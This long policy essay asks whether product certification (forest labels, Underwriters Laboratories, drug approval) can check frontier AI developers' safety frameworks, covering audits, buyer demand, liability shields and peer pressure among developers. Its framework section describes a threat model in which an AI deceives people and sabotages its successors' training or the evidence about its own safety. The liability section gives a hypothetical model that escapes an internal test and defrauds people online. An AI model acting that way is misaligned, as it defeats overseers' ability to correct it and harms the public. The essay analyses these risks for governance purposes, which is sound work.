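# Where lessons from product certification fail for frontier AI safety frameworks

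## How product certification works and what AI safety frameworks promise

In product certification, a body other than the producer checks a product, site or firm against a written standard and issues a certificate if it passes. These schemes cover timber, food, electrical goods, clothing factories and much else. Many are private. No law requires forest owners to seek a certificate for well-managed woodland, and those who seek one do so because some buyers look for the label.

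Frontier AI safety frameworks are much newer than product certification. In them, frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they apply when they find them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with a published framework as of May 2025. It also reports that customers, governments, rival developers and even many of a company's own staff often cannot tell whether the company does what its framework promises. Certification looks attractive because it exists to solve this kind of problem. Whether its methods would work here depends on how they operate, which is easiest to see by following a single certificate from the writing of the rules to the certificate's withdrawal.

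### The life of a forest certificate

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which runs one of the best-known schemes, has more than 1,000 individual and organisational members, including environmental groups, Indigenous peoples' organisations and forest companies. According to FSC's *Governance* page, members join an environmental, social or economic chamber. Each chamber holds a third of the votes, split equally between the global North and South, and an assembly of all members meets every three years to set policy. Forest companies therefore help set the standard they must meet, but they cannot set it alone.

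FSC writes the rules, and independent auditors, which it calls certification bodies, inspect the forests and issue the certificates. Assurance Services International (ASI) accredits the auditors, meaning that it approves them for this work and then monitors them. According to FSC's *Certification system* page, ASI checks every auditor each year, in its offices, remotely and in the field, and may suspend one that falls short. ASI has contracts with the auditors but not with the forest owners, so it cannot withdraw a forest's certificate. If it finds a problem at a forest, it can only report it to the auditor and verify that the auditor acts.

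The forest owner pays for the audit. FSC advises applicants to ask one or several auditors for a cost estimate and timetable, then sign with the one they prefer. Bureau Veritas, a large international auditor, states on its *FSC® certification documents and standards* page that its funding comes from the clients it certifies. FSC has no say in audit fees, though auditors must publish a general fee schedule. Auditors pass some of the money on to FSC through a yearly fee. For certified firms that process or trade timber, this fee depends on the firms' turnover. FSC's *Annual Administration Fee Update for Chain of Custody Certification* confirms that such fees supply most of its income. Both FSC and the auditors therefore earn more when more firms hold certificates.

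FSC tries to contain that incentive with rules about who can take part in certification. FSC's *General Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) bars anyone who has advised or worked for a forest owner from reviewing the audit or deciding on the certificate for at least three years afterwards. If an auditor has more than twenty certified forest clients in a country, none of its inspectors may take part in more than three audits of the same client in a row. The inspectors make a recommendation, and a technical expert who took no part in the audit must review their work before anyone decides on the certificate.

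What do the inspectors look at? FSC's *Specific Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) name three means: reading documents, visiting sites and interviewing people. The inspectors consult local stakeholders and apply the forest standard of the country or region. Large plantations and large natural forests get a preliminary assessment before the main one. When an owner has many similar tracts, the auditor visits a sample. For an owner with *y* tracts of the same type, the minimum number of visits at the main audit is

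x = 0.8 × √y, rounded up,

so an owner of 25 similar tracts can expect visits to four of them, and an owner of 100 to eight. Most certified forests then receive an on-site audit every year, with looser rules for small and community-run ones. In some countries FSC has a national assessment of which requirements forest owners tend to break. At the yearly checks, inspectors there need not go looking for evidence on the low-risk points unless somebody brings a substantiated complaint. That economy is possible because forestry has a long record of what goes wrong and where.

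Inspectors grade each failure as minor or major. Under FSC's definitions, a minor failure has limited effect, while a major one defeats, or is likely to defeat, the purpose of the requirement. An applicant must fix a major failure and its cause before it can get a certificate. It must correct a minor failure at once but has until the next yearly audit to fix the cause. If the cause remains by then, the failure becomes major. Five or more major failures at a yearly audit trigger a quick decision on suspension. The contract the owner signs gives the auditor, FSC and ASI access to premises, staff and confidential records, and lets the auditor arrive unannounced.

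A certificate lasts at most five years. It does not by itself show that a particular plank is certified, and the paper certificate carries a disclaimer to that effect. Each sawmill, paper maker or trader that wants to pass on the claim that material is certified needs its own certificate for keeping track of that material (the chain of custody), and a product counts as certified only if the claim appears on the sales and delivery documents. The holder also needs a licence to use FSC's trademark. Anyone can look up a certificate's status in a public database.

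The licence gives withdrawal its force. When an auditor suspends a certificate, the holder must immediately stop using the trademark and stop selling products that carry it, and must write to its certified customers within three days. The auditor must also update the database entry and give the reason within three days. If the holder has not fixed the problem within twelve months, or eighteen in exceptional cases, the auditor withdraws the certificate, and the holder must remove the marks from its products and advertising at its own expense.

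Auditors can lose their standing too. In December 2024, ASI suspended the worldwide chain-of-custody accreditation of RINA, an Italian auditor, for six months because external auditors in China had broken FSC's rules, according to RINA's *FSC®* page. When an auditor is suspended, its clients have six months to find another one or lose their certificates. Whatever its effect on forests, the system backs each promise with an outside party that has some power to act.

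### Products, production and management systems

Forest certification is only one of three kinds, and they support different claims.

To certify an electric heater, a laboratory runs samples of the design hot, covers their vents, pulls on their cords, and compares the results with fixed limits. The certificate covers every unit the factory builds to that design. It is informative because the units are alike and the test reproduces the conditions under which heaters cause fires.

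A forest or a clothing factory gets a certificate for its production methods. Nobody can tell from a plank how the owner treated the forest, so inspectors visit the forest. FSC therefore describes its forest scheme as "process certification".

The third kind covers a management system: the procedures, responsibilities and records by which a firm handles some class of problem. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) similarly distinguishes technical standards, which include uniform procedures for testing safety, from management standards, which specify how an organisation should run itself. Its example of a management standard is ISO 27001, for information security. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic holds a certificate for it. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic manages information security in an orderly way, but not evidence about whether one of its models could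 help somebody build a weapon.

A safety framework for frontier AI combines all three. It includes tests of the model, as for a heater, safeguards that must operate inside the company while the model is being built and used, as in a factory, and rules about who reports what to whom. A single certificate for "following the framework" would combine three claims that each need a different kind of evidence, and the management claim would be by far the easiest to check.

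### What a frontier AI safety framework contains

Frontier AI safety frameworks are essentially if-then plans. The developer names a capability that would be dangerous and tests its models for it. The developer then uses the results to help decide which safeguards to put in place and whether to continue training the model, use it internally or release it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has four capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. It reaches the higher one if it could replace one of the world's few leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting one.

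The third threshold is about misaligned AI, meaning systems with aims their makers did not intend. It applies once people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and can to some extent act independently and deceive people, so that sabotage with grave long-term consequences becomes plausible. Anthropic expects this to matter soonest inside the major AI companies, where a model might interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic would treat the fourth threshold, automated research, as reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled its earlier pace and automation was a plausible cause of much of the increase.

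The safeguards for the lower weapons threshold are fairly concrete. They include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), controls on who may bypass them, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security measures. The tests are much less settled, so an auditor would have few fixed criteria to check. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on what will then be needed to keep it safe. It instead recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low, and it concedes that they may differ a lot on what counts as a good one.

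The company decides whether to train or deploy a model. Anthropic undertakes to publish regular Risk Reports with its reasoning on whether the benefits of doing so justify the risks. Earlier versions of its policy were more binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original version required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of the framework, which it calls voluntary. The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry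 should do, and Anthropic declines to commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks both set capability thresholds, under different names. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "High" level, which called for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which called for safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "Critical Capability Levels" and relied on early-warning tests to detect when a model was approaching one. Homewood and colleagues observe that OpenAI and Meta define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released.

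Governments have begun to write safety frameworks into law, and GovAI credits the voluntary frameworks with providing a foundation for this. California's SB 53, a disclosure law, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act places a similar duty on large developers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and developers that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to writing a safety and security framework. A company's legal filings may be separate from its own policy, as at Anthropic, which keeps its responses to laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

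### Who writes the standard and who judges

More of the roles fall to one party than in the forest scheme. The developer writes its own standard, chooses the tests and for the most part decides whether it has complied.

An AI developer that writes its own safety standard can also rewrite it. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. FSC has issued six versions of its rules for auditors since 2002. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because AI changes faster than forestry and a policy unchanged since 2023 would be outdated by now. Anthropic also publishes its reasons for the changes. But a forest owner who finds an FSC requirement too costly has to persuade the other chambers to change it or give up the label, whereas a developer can change its own requirement.

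Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are enough to deal with the risk. In forestry, FSC's members debate what good forestry requires, and a separate auditor then only needs to check compliance with what they decide. No comparable body has settled what adequate safety requires for frontier AI. A clean compliance review would therefore show only that a company had followed a framework it wrote itself, and a weaker framework would be easier to comply with.

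Some outside checking exists. Homewood and colleagues report that by 2025 Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Anthropic's current policy has a section on external review of its Risk Reports, and the company plans to use at least one disinterested outside expert as a reviewer at the research-automation threshold. It grades its own progress on its safety roadmap, a list of public goals that it expressly does not treat as hard commitments. Under none of these arrangements does an outsider hold something of value that it can take back, like the trademark licence in product certification.

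Anthropic writes that the best way to put its industry recommendations into practice would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. In the shorter term, it suggests that standard-setting bodies and auditors might fill this role on a voluntary basis, which would be close to a certification scheme.

### Borrowing from certification, and a test for doing so

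Researchers proposed certification for AI before most of the frameworks existed. In 2021, Peter Cihon and colleagues argued that it could narrow the information gap between the firms that build AI systems and the people who buy, use or regulate them. In 2022, Graeme Auld and colleagues drew lessons for AI ethics standards from earlier experiments in private governance. In *Design-by-Analogy*, Faveri and Auld (2024) asked how the structure, function and enforcement of certification in environmental stewardship, farming and food, and international banking could inform programmes for AI. They were considering programmes such as Denmark's D-seal, which certify responsible or ethical AI in general. Catastrophic risk from a few frontier models is a harder case, and lessons that suit those programmes may not apply to it.

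Mueller and Yoo make the most confident argument for private standard-setting. They hold that voluntary standards, worked out by consensus among firms, academics and civil society, draw on better expertise than government regulation, adapt faster and work across borders more easily. They admit that nobody has to adopt such standards and that industry can capture the process, but they warn against rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an ideal that no real institution meets. The warning is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the processes they admire, which have worked for the internet and mobile networks, depend on something that frontier AI lacks.

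In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the proposal that governments should license frontier models much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. They begin with how drug approval combines compulsory testing with the power to refuse. A firm that expects a demanding regulator has reason to test more than it otherwise would, and a firm that wants its next drug approved has reason to behave well over the current one. They then list the conditions an industry must meet for this kind of regulation to work, and compare frontier AI with the list.

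| Condition | In drug approval | In frontier AI, according to Carpenter and Ezell |
|---|---|---|
| A clear unit to regulate | The molecule, which the law helps to define | Retraining or added software can change a model's risk, so it is unclear when a model counts as new |
| Identifiable firms | Patents, costs and regulation bring the firms into view | The original developers are well known for now, but others may modify and deploy their models |
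| Tests that measure risk | Known harms such as liver damage, probability models, large samples | Some harms are hard to imagine, and adversarial testing favours scenarios people have already thought of |
| Testing that others can see | The FDA registers drugs under study and sees trial results on roughly the firm's schedule | Developers are reluctant to share information and may leave internal tests undocumented |
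| Development that others can see | Insurers and drug lists make it hard to market an unapproved medicine | A developer could stay silent about a new model, though suppliers of computing power might notice |
| A supporting industry and professions | A manageable number of firms; doctors and other professions with standards of their own | High costs may keep developers few, but the surrounding professions and liability rules are at an early stage |

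They conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, and they see two main obstacles. The first is enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions on development and release. The second, which they think is perhaps more important, is that nobody has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI, whereas drug approval works with large samples and well-defined risks.

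Carpenter and Ezell do not treat this as proof of impossibility. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them once they were on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics matured and particular crises forced lawmakers to act. Frontier AI might follow a similar path from light rules to heavier ones. But Carpenter and Ezell also point out that learning gradually depends on being able to recover from mistakes, and the most severe AI harms could be hard to recover from.

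The same method works for private certification. The method is to take a practice that seems to succeed, identify the mechanism behind its success, list the conditions that mechanism needs, and check whether frontier AI meets them. A failed condition may weaken the lesson or remove it entirely. A difference between the two fields can also strengthen a lesson.

FSC's sampling rule does not carry over to frontier AI. Auditors can judge 25 tracts from four visits because the tracts are alike, bad forestry leaves traces they can find, and the harm from a missed violation is usually limited. A frontier developer has only a few models, which it and its customers keep changing, and one missed danger could outweigh everything the sample got right. The small number of developers is an advantage, though, because it makes examining all of them feasible. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation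 may depend on having few firms to watch.

The conditions do not have to hold perfectly, and certification should not have to meet a higher standard than drug approval. According to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite, companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later.

Five differences between certified products and frontier AI determine, in most cases, whether a lesson from certification carries over. First, buyers of frontier models have no equivalent of the label that timber buyers can look for when they cannot see the forest, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people other than the buyers. Second, a handful of companies build frontier models, while certification schemes have usually developed among many competing producers. Third, some of the danger arises inside the laboratory before there is anything to sell, when a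 developer trains a model or uses it for in-house research. Fourth, outsiders have limited access to the models and the tests, and no settled methods for judging what they are shown. Fifth, the harm that matters most is rare and catastrophic, so nobody can count past cases to learn whether a safeguard works.

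## Buyer demand for safety that buyers cannot see

Forest owners accept inspections because some buyers want labelled timber. A frontier developer would need a similar reason to accept demanding certification, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when customer demand provides one.

### When a certificate pays

The usual starting point is Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which imagines used-car owners who know how good their cars are and buyers who don't. In a dollar version of the example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers, so every car should be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody who understands this will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750,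 owners whose cars are worth more than that withdraw them too, and the average remaining car is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less than the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can keep such a market working. The seller of a guaranteed car bears the risk that it breaks down, and customers disappointed by a brand can stop buying it. Both remedies depend on buyers eventually finding out how good the product is.

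Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for products with qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give organic food, dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity as typical examples. A money-back guarantee does little to help someone buying tuna, because they cannot tell from the tin how the crew caught the fish.

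Auriol and Schilizzi (2003), in *Quality Signaling through Certification*, show that in an open market, a producer who lowers the quality of these hidden attributes saves money and loses no sales. Buyers expect this, so they ignore producers' claims and choose the cheapest product, and quality falls to the lowest level producers can supply. Certification can prevent this by letting buyers check the hidden attribute before they pay.

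It also has to be worth the producer's while. A firm that cares only about profit will seek a certificate when

extra revenue > cost of compliance + cost of the audit.

A certified firm may earn extra revenue from a higher price or from customers it would otherwise lose. Firms that already meet most of the standard need to spend the least on compliance, so they tend to seek certification first. Foster and Gutierrez (2016), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, found this pattern in Mexico's Clean Industry programme, where plants with lower compliance costs were more likely to certify. The certificates were still useful, because the authorities seem to have used them to decide where to send inspectors. But a scheme meant to change the behaviour of careless firms needs a larger reward than a scheme that only identifies careful firms.

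According to Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, America's National Board of Fire Underwriters set up a testing bureau in 1894 that later became Underwriters Laboratories. For a fee, it tested electrical fittings and devices and reported on their safety, which helped makers of good products stand out from inferior competitors. Fire insurers had an interest in the results because they paid for fire damage. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite Underwriters Laboratories as evidence that companies will voluntarily pay for certification if people avoid products that lack it.

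### Who bears the harm

Product certification exists to deal with hazards that buyers cannot see, such as a faulty thermostat inside a heater, so buyers' inability to see the hazards of frontier AI does not by itself make certification unworkable. Frontier AI differs from heaters in that the buyer of an AI service bears almost none of the catastrophic harm, and the certifier may not be able to see the hazard either.

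AI assessors are in a weaker position than a laboratory that tests heaters, which knows what starts fires. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to know. It adds that experts agree on little about which risks matter most and how they might arise. An honest certifier could therefore pass a dangerous model. Even a perfect test would not settle who pays for safety.

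Suppose that a certified heater cuts the chance of a $300,000 house fire by 1 in 10,000. To the person who buys it, that is worth

$300,000 × 1/10,000 = $30.

If better parts and testing add $10 to the price, the buyer is $20 better off and the manufacturer recovers its costs, so the arrangement works even if both act only in their own interest.

Now suppose that a safeguard on a frontier model cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by the same 1 in 10,000. It is worth

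$10 trillion × 1/10,000 = $1 billion

a year to the world. Shared equally among 8 billion people, that comes to 12.5 cents each. If the model has a billion users and every one of them pays 12.5 cents, the developer collects $125 million, an eighth of what the safeguard is worth. A safeguard that cost $300 million a year would be a bargain for humanity, but the developer would lose $175 million a year by installing it.

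Even the 12.5 cents is optimistic. A buyer who refuses to pay for the safer heater gets the more dangerous one, but a user who refuses to pay for the AI safeguard gets the same protection as everyone else, because the developer either installs it for all users or doesn't, and one customer's money will almost never decide which. Each user can therefore free-ride on the others, and if enough do, the developer collects almost nothing.

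The eighth is the share of the world's people who use the model, so it does not depend on the size or probability of the catastrophe. It would change if the harm fell mainly on users. AI also causes plenty of harm of that kind, such as bad advice, faulty code and leaked data, and there a certificate could work much as it does for heaters. Anthropic's information security certificate fits this pattern, since customers who ask about security are usually worried about their own data.

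### How retailers created demand for certified timber

Forest certification seems to show that buyers will pay for benefits that go mostly to other people. A shopper in Leeds gains almost nothing from better logging in Borneo, and people buy fair-trade coffee to help farmers they will never meet. Auriol and Schilizzi point out that a shirt is the same whether a child or an adult made it, yet many people will pay more to avoid child labour. If buyers will pay to protect strangers, they might also pay to prevent a catastrophe that could kill the buyers themselves.

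Shoppers were not the main source of early demand for certified wood. Around 1990, environmental groups protested at British do-it-yourself stores that sold tropical timber. In 1991 B&Q, one of the largest chains, set a target of buying wood only from well-managed forests by the end of 1995. It had no dependable way to check which forests were well managed at the time, and it became an early supporter of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993.

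Something similar happened in the United States. The Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, spent about two years protesting against Home Depot, then the world's largest retailer of lumber. In August 1999, Home Depot announced that it would stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and would favor certified wood. Lowe's, its main rival, made a similar promise a year later.

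The campaigners got around the free-rider problem by putting pressure on a few companies with valuable, easily damaged names, rather than persuading millions of people to pay more for planks. For those companies, the destruction of distant forests became a private cost, and they passed the pressure on to their suppliers. A sawmill that sought a certificate might get no higher price for its wood, but it kept a very large customer, which counts as extra revenue just as a premium does.

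This worked, within limits. In the late 1990s, certified wood made up only about half a percent of international trade in forest products. FSC certificates now cover well over 100 million hectares, but most of that land is in Europe and North America, not in the tropical countries whose forests had prompted the campaigns. Western retailers had no influence over people who cut trees for local use or to clear land for farms.

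The retailers could set terms for the wood they did buy because they had more bargaining power than the sawmills. Home Depot had many sawmills to choose from, and few of them could risk losing its business. Campaigners also had photographs of cleared forest to show the public, and FSC gave the retailers a label to ask for.

### Who could play the retailer's part for AI

Business customers, governments and investors are the obvious candidates to demand safety from frontier AI developers. They have taken limited action so far, and most of the writing about them in 2025 and 2026 is about what they should do.

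Like retailers, businesses that build on frontier models have reputations to protect and customers of their own. But retailers have bargaining power over their suppliers, whereas the few frontier developers have it over the many businesses that use their models. There is also no established certificate for catastrophic risk that these businesses could insist on. Their stake is small too. If a safeguard cut the annual chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000, a company that would lose $1 billion in that catastrophe should value the safeguard at $100,000 a year, which is little reason to give up the model that suits it best.

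Even for ordinary failures, the developer's incentives may not fully reflect its customers' interest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, but the developer decides how much to do, and pays for it, before bargaining with each agency over the fee. Because the agencies keep part of the benefit, the developer may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Competition generally leads the agencies to do more safety work of their own than would maximise the industry's profit.

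Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes by design. Including them would probably make the problem worse, because the agencies would bear only a small share of the harm and so would offer a developer little to prevent it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It found that business customers would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model and could use it in an argument about their own system. Frontier developers do not currently make these safety cases available. Large timber retailers, by contrast, could make a supplier's certificate a condition of doing business.

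*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a more hopeful account. It agrees that business customers struggle to judge the risks of AI systems, but describes a market forming to help them. Some AI vendors promise to compensate customers for certain losses, and start-ups such as Armilla AI and established insurers such as Chubb and Munich Re have begun to offer AI insurance. An insurer that must pay when a product fails has reason to check the product's quality, so the offer of cover can reassure a buyer much as a label would. The paper treats the presence of both demand and supply as evidence against a serious market failure, but concedes that it is too early to know whether any of this makes developers more careful.

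That conclusion is reasonable for losses that businesses expect to suffer or pay for themselves, but not for harm that falls on strangers and exceeds what any policy would cover. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for the operational risks of deploying and using AI, and less so for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They also note that some insurers have excluded AI from their policies.

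Governments have a better reason than businesses to care about catastrophe, because they act for a whole population. On the earlier figures, the safeguard would be worth about $42 million a year to the roughly 340 million people of the United States. Governments also buy a great deal of software. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require an audit before they buy frontier AI services for sensitive fields such as health and defence, and that they specify the risks it must cover, how thorough it must be and the accreditation the auditor needs. This would closely copy Home Depot's method, in which a big buyer names a certificate and insists on it.

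It is still advice to governments, though, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Not every frontier developer sells to government agencies. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, has not made selling to outside customers a priority, so a buyer's refusal would have little effect on it. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that market discipline alone can do much in a young industry where profits may be years away and some companies may see an advantage in cutting corners.

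It is less clear how strongly investors will demand safety. Brundage and colleagues report that investors are increasingly interested in AI-related risks, and suggest that audits could lower a developer's cost of raising money by making those risks easier to judge. But a shareholder in one AI company can lose no more than the value of the shares, however much others are harmed, and may gain a lot if the company gets ahead. A pension fund with holdings across the whole economy would lose far more in a catastrophe, so it has a stronger interest in preventing one, but like any user it is tempted to leave that work to others.

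*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which supports certification, considers the objection that certificates may change nothing if buyers do not care enough. It proposes building them into procurement rules, investors' checks, companies' risk management, insurance prices and regulation, and observes that labels in other sectors also needed the right surrounding conditions to be effective. The plan is sensible, but the paper accepts that demand for AI certificates has to be created, and it does not say who would do for AI what the campaigners did for timber. Those campaigners would have to make companies fear a disaster that has not happened, with no photographs of it to show them.

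If nobody creates that demand, developers may be worse off for being careful. Brundage and colleagues describe a version of Akerlof's problem in which responsible developers pay more for safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost. Audits would help buyers tell them apart, but for catastrophic risk, buyers also need a reason to act on the difference.

### Legal protection as the reward

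A legislature could reward certification with protection from lawsuits, which would give developers a reason to seek it even if it won them no customers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a scheme. A government commission would license several private bodies, of the kind that recent US bills call independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each body would publish technical standards for safety and security, and audit once a year the developers that volunteered for its certification. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of a certified developer's models could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongful injury and loss.

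Avoided liability then takes the place of extra revenue, and a developer will volunteer when

expected liability avoided > cost of compliance + cost of the audit.

An IVO could withdraw the protection from a developer that failed to comply, so, like a forest auditor, it could take away something the company wanted to keep. If the commission found that an IVO had been negligent, it could revoke the IVO's licence, and every developer certified by that IVO would immediately lose its protection. Ball intends this to discourage developers from crowding into the most lenient IVO.

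The offer of liability protection in exchange for certification appeals to developers only to the extent that they fear lawsuits. Ball argues that providers of basic technologies should not be held responsible for everything their customers do with them. Victims of telephone fraud, for example, cannot sue the telephone company. But if courts came to treat AI developers the same way, developers would already have the protection and would gain little from a certificate. The offer is valuable for now because the extent of their liability is uncertain. Ball considers it almost certain that frontier developers already face some tort liability, but judges, juries or legislatures have yet to decide how much.

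The main objection to protecting certified developers from lawsuits is that lawsuits are one of the few things that make developers pay for harm to strangers. A developer that may have to compensate victims has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damages it is likely to prevent, including precautions that are not in any standard. A protected developer has reason to do only what the certificate requires.

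Laboratory evidence gives this objection some support. Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment in which 936 participants played buyers and sellers in a market like the one for car repairs. Only the seller knew whether a buyer needed the cheap repair or the expensive one. Across sixteen combinations of rules, liability, which required sellers to provide a good enough repair, made a crucial difference. Letting buyers verify which repair they had received made little difference, as did letting sellers build a reputation. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable. On this evidence, giving up liability in exchange for better information looks like a poor trade. The comparison is loose, however, because sellers in the experiment could not break the liability rule, whereas tort law works through lawsuits after the event.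 The bad repairs in the experiment also hurt only the buyer.

Ball replies that the protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as a model that escapes from an internal test and defrauds people online. Ball adds that inspections would take place before anyone was hurt, whereas courts act afterwards. Ball also considers tort law poorly suited to the purpose because most cases end in settlement or dismissal, juries award very different sums for similar harms, and only about half of the money paid out reaches the victims. Liability may even discourage a company from looking too hard for a danger, since failing to prevent a harm is easier to defend if nobody had foreseen it.

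These are good points about the weaknesses of tort law, but under a liability shield the courts would not punish carelessness short of gross negligence, so the IVO would have to catch it. Trading liability for an audit makes the public safer only if the audit prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest where users knowingly misuse a model and the developer could not plausibly have stopped them even by following best practice.

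Ball also offers weaker versions, one of which suits catastrophic risk better than the full shield. It would apply the full shield only below a fixed level of harm, for example $500 million in property damage. Above that, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or developers could lose protection altogether. Developers would get relief from everyday lawsuits but still have reason to fear the largest ones. Another version would replace the shield with that presumption in all cases, though Ball expects some companies would then choose not to take part.

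Legislators have begun to choose among these options, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recounts. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in 2026 despite support from Fathom, a non-profit that turned Ball's ideas into model legislation and where Ball was a fellow. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would oblige the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs rather than reward them for doing so. AI Frontiers objects to such schemes because developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. It would prefer mandatory insurance.

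Connecticut has gone further than any of them. A law enacted in spring 2026 created a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department can approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. This preserves more of liability's deterrent effect than SB 813 would have, but gives developers less reason to apply. If few apply, the most likely explanation will be that the audit costs more than a better chance of winning a lawsuit in Connecticut is worth to them.

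## Rule-making and peer pressure among a handful of producers

A voluntary timber certification scheme can start with owners who already manage their woodland well, and each certified forest gains some protection whatever the neighbours do. The scheme can then grow site by site to cover thousands of forests. By contrast, perhaps a dozen companies build AI models at or near the frontier, and the behaviour of any one of them affects how much the others' caution achieves. Having so few producers makes some parts of private rule-making easier and others much harder.

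### Why small groups cooperate

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups can often do things that large ones cannot. Suppose that a serious accident would cost the AI industry $60 billion in lost business, and that a $500 million joint safety programme would cut the chance of one by ten percentage points. The programme would be worth $6 billion to the industry. If six firms shared that benefit equally, each would gain $1 billion, so any of them would profit even if it paid for the whole programme. If 6,000 firms shared it, each would gain $1 million and none would pay. Each of the six would still prefer a rival to pay, but in a group that small everybody can see who hasn't contributed.

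The calculation still leaves out the far larger losses of everyone else in a catastrophe.

An accident at one firm can hurt its competitors, partly because firms in the same industry share a reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one American chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the industry set up Responsible Care, its joint safety programme. American nuclear operators had a similar motive to prevent one another's accidents when they founded INPO, their own inspection body, after the Three Mile Island accident.

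One AI developer's release has already caused trouble for a rival. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government has since lifted both restrictions.

Rivals also copy each other's promises. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Peer pressure also passes through staff. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic,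 asked the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Because so many people in the field know their counterparts at other companies, a company may find it hard to skip a test without its rivals hearing.

Shared reputation is probably a weaker force in AI than in chemicals, though. Few people can name the company that runs a chemical plant, so an accident at one makes them suspicious of all chemical companies. The leading AI developers are well known, and a customer who loses faith in one can move to another, so a rival's accident may bring in business. Certification is meant to make developers easier to tell apart, but a developer whose certificate protects its reputation when other firms have accidents has less reason to police those firms. And firms that suffer from each other's accidents have a common interest in keeping near misses quiet.

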